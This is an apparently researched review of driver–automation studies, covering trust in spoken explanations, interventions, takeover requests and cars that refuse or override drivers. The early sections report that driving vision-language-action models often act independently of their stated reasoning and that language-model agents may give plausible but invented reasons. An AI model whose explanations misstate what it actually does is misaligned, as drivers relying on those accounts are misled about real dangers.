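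The best evidence about false explanations from language models comes from outside driving. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people used a language model to answer factual questions. When the model explained its answer, people relied on it more, whether the answer was right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. In a car, the view through the windscreen can serve as the source, but the driver has to check it while the car is moving and may have only a second or two before the explanation is out of date.

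The Danish participant trusted the programming more than the voice, but language models make this kind of judgment harder. *The Agent Is Not Your Driver* (Hardin, 2026) points out that a talking agent in a car is usually separate from the driving system. It may only watch what the car does and comment on it, like another passenger, but it speaks as if it were the car. According to Hardin, researchers have not studied how people react when they learn this. One experiment gave the driving system and the entertainment system different voices and found no significant difference in trust, so different voices alone may not be enough to make the separation clear.

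A car's explanation of its driving may be untruthful even when a single model does both the driving and the explaining. Some models take in camera images, write a few sentences of reasoning about the scene, and then produce a path for the car to follow. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested whether the path depends on the sentences. They altered the written reasoning of four such models, for example by changing a decision to steer left around a truck into a decision to steer right. They then measured how far the path moved, beyond what a harmless rewording would cause. For the most responsive model, Nvidia's Alpamayo-1.5, the largest effect was about a fifth of the effect of blanking out the cameras. For two others, AutoVLA and ORION, deleting the text moved the path more than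 changing its meaning did.

Manalu and colleagues also compared the direction stated in each model's reasoning with the side on which its path ended. AutoVLA's path matched its reasoning in 187 of 202 scenes on one set of driving data. Alpamayo-1.5's matched in only 71 of 155, about as often as a coin toss would. This comparison may be unfair to Alpamayo, because some of its decisions are small nudges around an obstacle. If the car nudges left on a road that bends to the right, its path can end on the right without contradicting the reasoning. But the results with edited reasoning also suggest that the reasoning has little effect on the path, as do those of *CausalDriveBench* (2026), in which researchers inserted reasons for emergency braking, for turning and for hard acceleration into the same scene. The paths were nearly identical as long as the models had camera images or a record of the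 car's recent motion.

This seems to support the Danish participant, since an explanation that has so little influence on the driving can be wrong while the driving is fine. But the reverse is also possible. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) traced the mismatch in 8 of 10 models to the step from reasoning to action, and described the stated reasoning as "a better plan that the model fails to execute". A driver who hears that the car is about to stop for a pedestrian, but feels it keep going, should not trust the programming over the explanation.

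Nobody seems to have run a version of the Danish experiment with a language model as the voice and a working brake. *Small Talk, Big Impact?* (2025) noted that earlier studies of conversational agents had mostly used simulators or Wizard-of-Oz set-ups, and that nobody had yet explored live language-model agents in conditional automation. Participants in the Danish experiment had nobody to ask if they doubted the "two cars" announcement. With a language model, a driver could ask about the other three cars and get a plausible but invented reason not to brake.

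### How large does an error have to be?

"No cars" led people to brake and "two cars" did not, but the two announcements differ in more than the size of the error. People can see at a glance that "no cars" is false, but they have to count to check "two cars". "Two cars" is also easier to explain away, because perhaps only two of the five mattered. And "no cars" suggests that the car cannot see other traffic. An experimenter could separate the size of the error from these other differences by placing a single car at the junction and having the voice announce none. The number would then be off by only one, but the mistake would still be obvious and dangerous.

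There is some evidence that a false explanation lowers confidence more when it implies danger. Among the videos in which the car misdescribed its own action, Kaufman and colleagues identified those where the announced action would have caused a crash. Confidence in the driving was almost half a point lower for these than for the others, on a scale of 0 to 10. The preference for taking control did not change significantly, but it had little room to change, since only 16% of people still wanted to rely on the car after explanations this bad.

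Whether the car's movement fits the false statement probably also matters. The Danish car announced that there were no cars and then entered the junction without slowing, as a car that had failed to detect the traffic would. In the virtual reality study, the car called a pedestrian a cyclist but stopped anyway, and people became more anxious without feeling much more urge to take over. This might explain why a mistake that sounds serious sometimes has little effect. If so, fewer people would brake at the Danish junction if the car visibly slowed for the traffic while announcing that there were no cars.

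A car could also help drivers act on its errors by reporting how uncertain its information is. Andersen and colleagues deliberately left this out to imitate a faulty sensor, so the car's voice announced the wrong number as confidently as the right one. They cite a 2013 experiment in which drivers who received information about the car's uncertainty trusted it less and took control faster when a dangerous situation arose. However, this only works for errors that the software can detect. If a sensor fails without any sign of a fault, the driver has to notice the five cars herself.

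## When do drivers overrule a car that is in control?

Drivers sometimes overrule a car that is working properly and giving them accurate information. They may be in a hurry, dislike the way it drives, or doubt that it has detected what they can see. Whether they are wrong to overrule it depends on what the car and the driver could each detect, as at the Danish junction.

### Stuck behind a slow car in the fog

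In 2016, Hock, Kraus and colleagues at Ulm University in Germany tested whether a car could persuade its driver not to overtake dangerously (*Elaborating Feedback Strategies for Maintaining Automation in Highly Automated Driving*). Using virtual reality headsets, 38 people rode in a simulated automated car on a foggy country road. The car soon caught up with another doing 60 km/h and stayed behind it. Participants could switch the automation off and overtake whenever they liked. At first they could see 200 metres ahead, and over the four-minute drive the fog thinned in steps until they could see 1,100 metres. The experimenters told them that the car's sensors had the same range as their own eyes.

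The car was silent for one group. For a second group, a synthetic voice explained five times why the car was staying where it was, for example because the fog was too dense. A third group heard the same voice and also had a virtual co-driver in the passenger seat. The voice tried to persuade drivers to leave the automation on but never told them to. The published percentages imply group sizes of 12, 14 and 12.

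| | Silent car (12) | Voice (14) | Voice and co-driver (12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtook at 200 m visibility | 11 | 4 | 6 |
| Overtook at 500 m | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Overtook at 800 m | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Overtook at 1,100 m | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Kept the automation on to the end | 0 | 4 (28%) | 1 (8%) |

Hock and colleagues calculated that a driver needed to see about 635 metres ahead to overtake safely, because the manoeuvre took 12 seconds, in which the driver's car would cover 300 metres and an oncoming one 335. By this standard, all 12 people in the silent car overtook when it was dangerous, as did 9 of the 14 who heard the voice and 7 of the 12 who also had the co-driver. The voice made people wait much longer before overtaking, 155 seconds on average against 69 without it.

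The co-driver did not make the car detectably more persuasive. Eleven people found it uncanny, and seven found it distracting because they had to turn their heads to see it. A more likeable character might do better, but this result does not support the idea that a car needs a humanlike body to influence its driver.

The payment scheme probably encouraged participants to disregard the voice. They earned one euro per kilometre, so they got 6 euros for staying behind the slow car and up to 9 for overtaking at once. Anyone who crashed or broke the speed limit would get only the minimum, which seems to have been the same 6 euros. Participants therefore had almost nothing to lose by overtaking in the fog, unlike drivers on a real road.

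The voice also kept arguing against overtaking after the fog had thinned enough to make it safe. Ten people still had the automation on when visibility reached 800 metres, and five of them never overtook. This counts as success if the aim is to keep people from switching off the automation, but by then the car was driving slowly for no safety benefit. The persuasion that had kept some drivers from overtaking dangerously was also stopping others from overtaking when it was safe.

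Surprisingly, the three groups trusted the car about equally, with average scores between 5.2 and 5.3 out of 7. The voice may have worked simply by giving a reason. A driver in the silent car could not tell whether it was staying back because of the fog or because it could not overtake at all.

### Interventions nobody asked for

The drivers in Ulm had a reason to hurry, but people also intervene when a car is acting to prevent a crash. *Do you trust me?* (2023), a study by researchers at Virginia Tech and Ford, reviews two simulator experiments on this. In Becker, Brandenburg and Thüring (2022), the automated car braked hard when another vehicle cut in, and drivers intervened between 15.7% and 25.5% of the time. In Karakaya and Bengler (2021), more than half of the drivers intervened during a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings the car to a safe state, such as a stop, if the driver does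 not take over.

In the Virginia experiment, which used a real car, only two of the 36 participants intervened. It was a Wizard-of-Oz study, with an experimenter driving from the back seat using a second set of controls. The participants, aged 30 to 75, spent about two hours in the car on public roads and then went on to a test track. There the vehicle in front moved aside or braked, revealing a cardboard box in the road, and their own car either stopped short of the box or swerved around it. One person intervened when the car stopped and one when it swerved. Cameras recorded 34 of the participants, 22 of whom were looking at the road just before the manoeuvre began, so inattention alone doesn't explain why most people didn't intervene.

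The manoeuvre was fairly gentle. It began when the car was almost four seconds from the box, whereas the gaps in the hard-braking experiment were between 0.05 and 0.31 seconds. Participants may also have been relying on a human rather than the automation, because the researchers had told them that an experimenter in the back seat could take control in an emergency. With only 36 people, two interventions are compatible with a true rate as high as 19%. The difference from Karakaya and Bengler's result is therefore real, but the difference from the low end of the hard-braking result could be chance.

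Drivers intervened in about a fifth of cases in a simulator study by Muslim, Abe and colleagues (2024), *What Makes Conditional Automation Drivers Decide to Intervene?* The 23 participants were all researchers at the Japan Automobile Research Institute. Each rode through 12 versions of a street where a stopped vehicle blocked the lane. The automated car drove slowly around the obstacle if nothing was coming the other way, and otherwise stopped and waited. The experimenters told participants that the car would never ask them to take over, but not that it could handle every version by itself.

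| Oncoming traffic | Participant took over |
|---|---|
| None | 8 of 92 (9%) |
| Near (a vehicle every 3 seconds) | 15 of 92 (16%) |
| Far (a vehicle every 24 seconds) | 34 of 92 (37%) |

Participants took over 57 times in 276 overtakings, and 108 times they wanted to take over but didn't. They intervened most often when the right decision was least obvious. Nobody could sensibly pull out when a vehicle passed every three seconds, but when one passed every 24 seconds, many human drivers would have gone while the automated car waited.

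Muslim and colleagues concluded that participants took over because the car's driving seemed unsafe to them, not because they wanted to attempt something that the car had ruled out as unsafe. Many did doubt that it had detected distant vehicles, but others complained that it was slow or too cautious, and some were probably just impatient. About half of the interventions came while the car was still approaching the obstacle, when a driver could take over and go ahead of the oncoming traffic. When there was a distant vehicle, participants also finished the manoeuvre significantly faster than the automation did.

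These participants knew far more about automation than most drivers, and their trust in automated vehicles rose over the course of the experiment. They still overruled the car, so an intervention is not necessarily a sign of general distrust and can instead reflect disagreement about a single situation, such as a parked van.

How much effort it takes to intervene also matters. In *Take the Wheel* (2016), Mok, Johns and colleagues made the car in Stanford's simulator weave within its lane four times, for ten seconds each. Ten of the participants could correct the car only by pressing a button and taking over completely, and five of them intervened. Another ten could also hold the steering wheel briefly and let the automation resume when they let go, and nine of them intervened. In the published test, this difference is right at the usual 5% threshold, but Fisher's exact test, which is better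 suited to such small groups, gives p ≈ 0.14, so the result is suggestive at best. It is more telling that four of the five who intervened in the button-only group began by grabbing the wheel, although nobody had told them that this would do anything.

If people do put up with bad driving because taking over is a nuisance, a low rate of intervention is not good evidence that they are content with the car. It would also be a poor measure of obedience, because a driver who wants a small correction but has no way to make one looks the same as a driver who wants no correction.

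### How an intervention can cause a crash

On the Virginia test track, a driver could spoil a correct manoeuvre by overruling the car. The car began to brake roughly 78 metres from the box, at a speed of about 20 metres per second. At the planned deceleration of 0.3 g (about 3 m/s²), it would stop after 68 metres, about 10 metres short of the box.

Suppose that one second into the manoeuvre the driver taps the brake in alarm, which in this car switches the automation off. She then lifts her foot and needs another second to decide what to do, while the car rolls on for 17 metres. If she now brakes as hard as the automation did, she hits the box at about 23 km/h. She can still avoid it by braking slightly harder, at 0.35 g. But the margin for error disappears quickly, and there is none in a manoeuvre that starts a fraction of a second before a collision.

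Interrupting a swerve may be worse. The driver may have her hands off the wheel, as both people who intervened in Virginia did beforehand, and the car may already be halfway into the next lane when she brakes. Staying in the lane and braking hard might have been safe, as might completing the swerve, but braking partway through the swerve may not be.

*Do you trust me?* reviews experiments that suggest this risk is real. Roche and colleagues found in 2022 that drivers who intervened in a critical lane change tended to leave the lane unsafely or hit an obstacle. In an earlier study of critical braking, drivers who intervened tended to brake too hard or change lanes unnecessarily. Both experiments required participants to intervene, so they included people who would otherwise have left the car alone. However, some voluntary interventions in the study by Becker and colleagues also led to collisions.

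The two people who intervened in Virginia did so safely. One steered around the box instead of stopping in front of it, perhaps copying the vehicle ahead, and the other followed almost the same path the automation would have taken. Two cases are too few to estimate how often interventions go well, and these drivers had more time than most.

### Cars that ask first

A car could avoid some of these interruptions by checking with the driver before it starts a manoeuvre. It can announce the manoeuvre and go ahead unless the driver objects, or it can wait for permission.

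The first arrangement resembles a 2019 experiment by Woide, Stiegemeier and Baumann, described in *A Methodical Approach to Examine Conflicts in Context of Driver-Autonomous Vehicle-Interaction*. In Ulm's fixed-base simulator, the car came up behind slower traffic on a country road and either overtook or stayed behind. A screen showed the car's current and planned manoeuvres, and the 29 participants could cancel any of them by taking over. There was either no fog or enough to limit visibility to 50, 100 or 150 metres.

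Participants in effect approved the manoeuvres they would have chosen themselves based on what they could see. They cancelled 2% of the car's overtaking manoeuvres in clear weather and 83% when visibility was 50 metres. When the car stayed behind slower traffic, they cancelled 95% of these manoeuvres in clear weather, in order to overtake by themselves, and only 6% at 50 metres.

This is reasonable if the car can see no further than the driver, but the experimenters had stressed that its sensors could see through the fog. If so, a driver who cancelled an overtaking manoeuvre at 50 metres took control from a car that could see further than she could, and then had to drive through the fog herself.

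The participants had good reason to doubt the sensors, though. During the practice drive the radar had failed once, and the car had braked sharply and abandoned an overtaking manoeuvre. The experimenters had also asked them to question the car's decisions and to take over whenever they disagreed. The 83% therefore doesn't measure how often drivers would object if nobody had asked them to look for problems. But because the same people saw every condition, the experiment does show how completely visibility can reverse their preferences.

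*Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) tested a simulated car that sometimes asked for permission to act. At the University of Michigan, 32 people each took four drives of six to eight minutes. On one drive the car explained nothing. On another it explained each unexpected action seven seconds in advance, and on another just afterwards. On the remaining drive it gave the reason and then asked for approval, for example with "Emergency vehicle approaching, pull over and stop?" If the participant refused, the car did not take the action.

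Participants gave higher trust ratings to the car that explained its actions in advance and then acted than to the asking car, and they also preferred it. Du and colleagues had expected people to trust the asking car most, because it gave them a veto. Participants also rated the asking car as less intelligent. When they ranked the four drives by trust, however, the two cars did not differ significantly, so the evidence on trust is mixed.

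The questions may have been part of the problem. Besides the question about the emergency vehicle, the car asked whether to slow down for a vehicle with its hazard lights on and whether to take another route because the lane markings were unclear. A competent driver would not need to ask a passenger about the emergency vehicle or the hazard lights. The other drives also contained different events, so people may have been reacting to the events as well as to being asked. A fairer test would have the car ask about matters of taste, such as whether to overtake a slow lorry or stay behind it.

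The experiment also measured people's attitudes but not how well they used their veto. A veto doesn't improve safety if the driver approves every request, and it reduces safety if the driver refuses at random. Because asking for approval takes time, a car can give seven seconds' notice before changing route, but not when a box appears in the road.

### When the driver wants to break the law

In all of these cases, the driver and the car share the goal of arriving safely. Their goals can also conflict, for instance when the driver wants to stop where stopping is illegal. *Law and order* (Stampf, Knuth and colleagues, 2024) began with an online survey of 49 people in Germany, who watched videos of an automated car that kept to the speed limit while others passed it, left a safe gap that other drivers kept filling, and drove past a waiting friend because she was standing in a no-stopping zone.

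Most respondents said they would have driven differently themselves. In the case of the waiting friend, 37 of the 49 said this, and nearly all of them would have stopped for her. But only 17 wanted the car to behave differently, though about three quarters said they would take control in this situation. People apparently want the car to obey the law but also want to be able to take over and break it themselves.

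The team then put 30 people in a headset simulator and asked them to pick up a man who was standing in a no-stopping zone. They could stop beside him illegally or drive on to a car park and wait about a minute for him to walk there. Each participant did this ten times, twice with each of two versions of manual driving and three versions of automation. In the automated versions the steering wheel was retracted and they gave the car spoken requests, which a hidden experimenter carried out. When someone asked for an illegal stop, the car did one of three things:

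- It offered to hand over the driving, which gave the participant both control and responsibility.
- It asked "Should I stop here anyway?" and did so if the participant confirmed, which shifted responsibility but not control.
- It refused and drove to the car park, which left both with the car.

| | Illegal stops (of 60 drives) | Perceived conflict with the car (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Manual driving | 52 | 1.80 |
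| Manual driving with a warning | 47 | 3.24 |
| Car hands over control and responsibility | 41 | 3.15 |
| Car hands over responsibility only | 46 | 3.32 |
| Car refuses | 0 | 3.29 |

Having to accept responsibility explicitly hardly deterred participants. The obedience experiments suggested that people will do things they would otherwise avoid when someone else accepts responsibility. Here the car handed responsibility back to the participants, and in most drives they accepted it and went ahead. However, they faced no real fine, and there was no traffic that could hit the car from behind. Stampf and colleagues also note that under German law the driver was fully liable at the time, so accepting responsibility might have made little difference in court.

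Perceived conflict was about the same in all three automated versions and in the manual version with a warning. The reminder that stopping was illegal seems to have been enough to create the conflict, and the car's refusal did not make it worse. Refusal did not reduce trust either. Because it also prevented every violation, Stampf and colleagues recommend it over the alternatives.

This conclusion depends heavily on how minor the consequences of a refusal were. Everyone still picked up the man, after a wait of about a minute. A driver whose child has been taken ill, or who feels unsafe where the car proposes to stop, might feel very differently about a car that refuses her request. Even in this mild case, four participants reported that they trusted the car less after it questioned or refused their requests. Another trusted the car more, but added, "I only feel somewhat powerless when my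 request to stop is not implemented". The participants were also between 18 and 34 years old, and ten encounters in an hour can't show whether people would go on accepting refusals for years.

### Cars that overrule their drivers

Taking control from a person who is driving is a bigger step for a car than refusing to stop illegally when it is already driving. Maurer, Erbach and colleagues tested this in *Designing a Guardian Angel* (2018) with 24 people from the engineering company Bosch and a nearby university. Each participant drove a simulator manually, and the car overrode them twice.

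In one event, a police car sped across a junction just as the participant pulled away, and the automation braked and steered to avoid it. The other event involved no danger. The experimenters had asked the participant to take a photograph and write a message on a phone so that she would miss a turning, and the automation braked hard at the last moment and made the turn for her. In both events, half of the participants heard a beep and half heard a spoken explanation.

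Twenty-three of the 24 drivers wanted the safety override in their own car, but opinions were mixed on the override in which the car took the turning. During the safety override, most drivers kept their foot on the accelerator. When the car took the turning, drivers resisted by steering the other way, braking or accelerating.

Drivers may accept an override when it protects them and resist when it is merely convenient, but they may also have resisted the left turn because they had no idea what was happening. They could see the police car, whereas they were looking at a phone when their own car suddenly turned left. To tell these explanations apart, an experiment would need a dangerous situation that the driver can't see, such as a vehicle hidden by fog. An override would also be most useful in that kind of situation.

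The participants' views were less settled than one would expect from the 23 out of 24. In a questionnaire that asked about trust and responsibility in more general terms, only eight were willing to hand over control in critical situations, while ten were undecided and six wanted to drive without automation. The questions were different, so the answers need not conflict, although Maurer and colleagues regard them as a contradiction. Someone can want a car that brakes for a police car she hasn't noticed and still not want to give it full responsibility whenever things get dangerous.

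The main argument for letting a car override its driver is that when a crash is a second away, the driver has no time to understand a warning and choose the right response. Maurer and colleagues argue that a car that can detect and avoid an imminent accident is ethically obliged to intervene. The car's sensors may also work in darkness or fog, and it can act when the driver is asleep or distracted. Trains and Airbus aircraft already have automation that can override the operator in critical situations.

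One objection is that an override that works must also ignore the driver when she is right. Most participants had a foot on the accelerator during the safety override, so it could not have worked if pressing a pedal cancelled it, as it does in many automated cars. But the car can't tell from the pedal whether the driver's foot has frozen in place or she is deliberately accelerating out of danger. If the car ignores the pedal and its sensors are mistaken, she can't correct them.

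False alarms therefore do much more harm when a system overrides the driver than when it only gives a warning. A driver can ignore a warning that is wrong two times out of three, as in the invented example of the 1,000 junctions, but an override that was wrong as often would repeatedly brake hard for no reason, with other vehicles behind the car. It would also soon lose users, since 14 of the 24 participants said they would stop using such technology after it had behaved erratically and lost their trust.

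Participants also had practical objections. Twenty-three wanted a warning before the car took control, but there is not enough time to give one. Some did not know when the override was over, and one asked, "may I now drive again?" Another feared losing driving skills by depending on the function that caught the missed turning.

A car seems justified in overriding its driver when the harm is serious, there is no time to consult her and the sensors are very rarely wrong. Automatic braking before a collision can meet these conditions. Braking hard to keep her from missing a turning does not, because she can always turn round and the braking creates a new danger.

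### Can a driver's state of mind predict when she will switch off?

If a car could predict when its driver will intervene, it might explain its actions in time to prevent an unnecessary intervention. Jeevanandam and Jain built a model for this purpose at Purdue University, described in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance* (2025). They define reliance as having the automation switched on, which is broader than the definition used for alarms.

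The model follows three quantities from one second to the next: the driver's trust in the automation (*T*), how much risk she perceives (*R*) and her mental workload (*W*). Each has an equation of the same form. For trust it is

*T*(next second) = *a* × *T*(now) + *b* × *d* + *c*.

Here *d* is 1 if the road is complicated and 0 if it is not. The number *a* measures how much of the current trust carries over, *b* how strongly a complicated road affects trust, and *c* any steady drift. The model predicts that the automation will be on if trust is above its threshold, perceived risk is below its threshold, or workload is above its threshold. Otherwise, it predicts that the driver will switch the automation off. Each driver has her own values for 12 parameters, which are the three numbers in each of the three equations and the three thresholds.

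Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver's trust starts at 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 and that her threshold is 0.5. Let *a* be 0.98, *b* be −0.01 and *c* be 0.014. On an easy road her trust stays at 0.7. When she enters a construction zone, it starts to fall towards 0.2 and drops below the threshold after 26 seconds. If she also perceives high risk and her workload is low, the model predicts that she will switch the automation off at that point.

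The data for the model came from 16 people aged 19 to 31 who drove through a simulated city with several construction zones. They could switch the automation on and off as they wished, and they rated their trust, perceived risk and workload when the simulation paused at certain junctions. The automation never made a mistake, but they did not know this. For 13 of the 16, the fitted model was right more than 80% of the time about whether the automation was on. Its predictions depended mostly on trust and perceived risk. Workload mattered for only one person, perhaps because participants had nothing to do except drive or watch the car.

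The 80% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because many drivers leave the automation in one state for most of a journey. For four participants, the predicted trust, risk and workload never crossed a threshold, so the model predicted no switching. It still scored 90% for one of them and 100% for two others. A useful model has to predict when drivers switch, and overall accuracy can hide a failure to do so.

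As a harder test, Jeevanandam and Jain used the model to predict new behaviour. For the seven people whom it fitted well, they estimated the parameters from the first half of each drive and predicted the second half. Accuracy was above 80% for four of them, but only 67%, 41% and 36% for the others. For one participant, the model correctly predicted all three interventions in the second half after about five minutes of driving and seven sets of ratings. This is promising, but a car that acted on such predictions would have badly misjudged some of these drivers, even though they were chosen because the model fitted them well.

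Part of the difficulty may be that the model leaves out what the driver wants. In the fog at Ulm, drivers trusted the silent car as much as the talking one but overtook much sooner in it. Several said afterwards that they had been bored or had wanted the extra 3 euros. The model would predict that a driver who trusts her car completely and sees little risk in leaving it in control will leave it on, but she may switch it off because she is late for work and it is too slow.

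## Do drivers take the wheel when the car asks?

Drivers in simulators and on test tracks nearly always take over when the car gives a clear takeover request. They do much worse when the automation stops working without one. Even drivers who take the wheel promptly may still drive badly for the next few seconds. The request matters most in conditional automation, because drivers who are allowed to look away from the road may have no other cue to look back.

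### What happens after the alert

Suppose a driver is watching a film on the motorway when her car detects a crash ahead that it can't deal with. A chime sounds and a message appears. She has to notice the alert and realise that it is about the driving. She looks up at the road, puts her hands on the wheel and moves a foot to the pedals. Then she has to work out where the obstacle is, how fast she is approaching it and whether the next lane is free. She decides whether to brake or change lanes, and does it. Some of these steps overlap, since she can reach for the wheel while still looking for the obstacle.

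The physical steps are the more predictable ones. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles and cites evidence that the time people need to get their hands and feet ready changes little between situations. It therefore defines takeover time as the time from the request to the driver's first deliberate input, usually turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10%. The time budget is how long the car would take after the request to reach the obstacle if it kept its speed and lane.

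In a 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers travelling at 120 km/h took 2.89 seconds on average to act when warned seven seconds before an obstacle, and 2.10 seconds when warned five seconds before it. A car at that speed covers about 33 metres every second, so the seven-second warning came 233 metres before the obstacle.

| | Five-second warning | Seven-second warning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the obstacle at the request | 167 m | 233 m |
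| Distance covered before the driver acts | 70 m | 96 m |
| Distance left | 97 m | 137 m |
| Braking needed to stop in time | 0.59 g | 0.41 g |

The average driver given seven seconds' warning covers about two fifths of the distance before she responds. She can still stop, but she has to brake harder than the 0.3 g the automated car used on the Virginia test track. A driver who takes five seconds to respond has only 67 metres left and must brake at 0.85 g, which is close to the limit of an ordinary car on a dry road. A driver who takes five and a half seconds cannot stop in time by braking alone.

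People acted 0.8 seconds sooner when they had less warning, but this recovered only 26 of the 67 metres they had lost to the later warning. If the car starts braking when it asks the driver to take over, the driver has more time than the table shows.

### How long do drivers need?

In a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies, Bo Zhang and others found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. The averages for individual cases ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, partly because some situations were more urgent than others. Even in the same situation, most drivers respond within a few seconds but a minority take far longer, so a warning timed for the average driver will be too short for many others.

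Traffic can affect takeover time more than what the driver was doing beforehand. In a 2016 experiment by Körber and colleagues, young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. A phone conversation in light traffic added less than 0.2 seconds. Most of the variation may come from making sense of the scene, because a crowded road takes longer to check. Older drivers were no slower in that experiment, but they were 0.7 seconds slower in a 2018 experiment in which people had been reading.

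A longer warning helps only up to a point, because drivers use some of the extra time. In a 2024 experiment, their average takeover time rose from 2.07 seconds with a three-second warning to 3.47 seconds with an eleven-second one. A very early request can also look like a false alarm. At 120 km/h a car covers 500 metres in fifteen seconds, so a driver given that much warning may look up and see a clear road.

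Liang and colleagues propose that a car should predict how long its driver will need to take over, then add a buffer. In the experiments they compared, the recommended warnings left an average of 6 seconds after a takeover time of 2.65 seconds. The idea is sensible, but the drivers who most need a longer warning are the unusually slow ones, who may also be the hardest to predict.

Most of this research measures how fast people obey rather than whether they do, because the experimenters tell them to take over when asked. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), a simulator experiment at Delft, participants had instructions to take over immediately and received nine requests, each seven seconds before a collision would occur. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes a similar set-up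 in which each request came between 30 and 60 seconds after the automated driving began. A driver who expects a request within a minute is much better prepared than one who has been watching a film for an hour.

### Alerts on the test track

The US government's three test-track experiments from 2015 varied the alert. In the first, 25 people in a prototype Level 2 car did tasks on a tablet, such as sending an email, and received 18 alerts in 90 minutes. In the second, 56 people each took three one-hour drives, and the experimenter sometimes made the car drift out of its lane, with or without an alert. The third used a car that behaved like a Level 3 system, and its 25 participants could use a tablet as they pleased.

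| Situation | Average time to regain control |
|---|---|
| Level 2, light only | 4.8 s |
| Level 2, light and vibrating seat | 1.3 s |
| Level 2, lane drift with an alert | 2.4 s |
| Level 2, lane drift without an alert | 4.4 s, among those who reacted unaided |
| Level 3, urgent alert, no visible danger | 2.3 s |
| Level 3, urgent alert, box in the road | 2.1 s |
| Level 3, alert in stages | 17.0 s |

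Drivers can easily miss a light when they are looking at a tablet. Participants took 6.3 seconds on average to respond to a yellow light and 2.9 seconds to a red one, and some never noticed the yellow light. A vibrating seat largely solved this problem because participants could feel it wherever they were looking. With the vibration, they responded as quickly to a mild alert as to an urgent one.

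The drivers behind the 17 seconds in the last row were arguably doing as they were told. The staged alert began with a message asking them to prepare for manual control and a countdown showing how long they had, and everyone took over before the third of its four stages. But Blanco and colleagues also describe some people delaying because they wanted to finish what they were doing on the tablet. The times alone can't distinguish these people from drivers who were just using the period they had been given.

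### When the automation fails silently

In the lane drifts, drivers were much more likely to take over without being told by the experimenter if the car alerted them. The experimenter had to tell only 1 of 54 people to take over when there was an alert, compared with 23 of 49 when there was none. Those 23 had no request to refuse, but they were supposed to be supervising a Level 2 car.

*Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention*, a 2021 survey of the field, cites a simulator experiment in which 75% of participants could not keep the car in its lane after the automation switched off without warning. In a 2008 simulator experiment by Flemisch and colleagues, the automation failed just before a curve while participants were busy with a display in the car, and all of them left the road.

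People's reactions to a silent failure depend heavily on what they can see. *The effects of driving with different levels of unreliable automation* (de Winter, Stanton and colleagues, 2016) describes two simulator experiments with 24 and 27 people, mostly students at the University of Southampton. The participants knew that the automation might fail. In the first experiment, the car approached a red light, slowed to 11 km/h as if to stop, and then switched its automation off 12 to 20 metres before the junction. Unless the driver braked, the car rolled through the red light. Eight of the 24 people rolled through when the whole drive was automated, and 10 of the 24 did when only the junctions were.

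At 11 km/h those drivers had between 4 and 6.5 seconds to react, about as long as drivers get in many takeover requests. But a car slowing down for a red light looks as if it is working properly. The same people hardly ever failed when the hazard was obvious. A pedestrian or a dog walked into the road once in each of their four drives, and only 1 of the 96 encounters ended in a collision. In the second experiment, when a large stop sign appeared on the screen, people braked after about a second in every mode.

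Some of the red-light violations may have had nothing to do with automation, because four of the 24 also ran at least one red light when driving themselves. However, they had a whole drive's worth of chances to run a light when driving themselves, and only two when the automation failed.

In Philadelphia, 60 people in three age groups (16 to 19, 30 to 55, and 65 and over) rode in a simulated car that unexpectedly headed for a closed motorway exit. They had 6.2 seconds to brake, apparently without any alert. Research In Action's *How Age and Gender Affect Emergency Takeover in Self-Driving Cars*, from around the start of 2020, reports that 40% of participants crashed, "and 21% of them did not react at all". The second figure could refer to all the participants or only to those who crashed, though 21% of 60 is not a whole number, while 21% of the 24 who would have crashed is about five.

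Everyone who reacted within four seconds avoided the crash. Half of the oldest group crashed, and a few of them had fallen asleep. People with a mental task during the drive did better than those without one. From the videos, the task seemed to have kept them awake. A ban on all distractions could therefore make long, boring drives more dangerous, although this reasoning doesn't extend to tasks that keep a driver's eyes off the road.

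### Taking over well

A driver obeys a takeover request once she has the controls, but she may not be driving safely. She may brake without checking her mirrors, or steer into an occupied lane. Her reaction time is a poor guide to how well she has obeyed. In the second Southampton experiment, the car in front braked suddenly, and people reacted after an average of 1.29 seconds when using adaptive cruise control, which manages speed but not steering, and 1.53 seconds when driving manually. Yet all five collisions happened with the cruise control on. It had been following the other car at 23 metres, while the manual drivers had chosen to stay 40 metres back and so had more time to react.

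*The Driver Has Control*, a 2015 Stanford study by Johns, Miller and colleagues, looked at the first seconds after a handover. The 47 students in the experiment got a two-second spoken message and a five-second countdown. They were supposed to press a button to show that they were ready, but the car handed over at the end of the countdown even if they had not. In the next four seconds, students whose car had been doing only the steering turned the wheel much more unevenly than students who had driven manually throughout. The simulator may have caused this, because it disconnected the steering wheel during automated steering. If a student had turned the wheel in the meantime, the car jerked when the wheel was reconnected.

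Hazards appeared 5, 10 and 15 seconds after the handovers, and Johns and colleagues detected no difference in how well the groups avoided them. With only 10 to 14 people in each group, they could have missed a moderate difference. The hazards also came at least 12 seconds after the first warning, so the study did not test how well drivers avoid a hazard when they have only seven seconds in total.

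Recordings from real roads show that danger can keep growing after a driver takes control. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of Level 2 cars. The car had not requested many of these takeovers. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. Time to collision is how long the two vehicles would take to hit each other if neither changed speed. In 78.5% of these cases, it fell lower in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, it reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the takeover on average.

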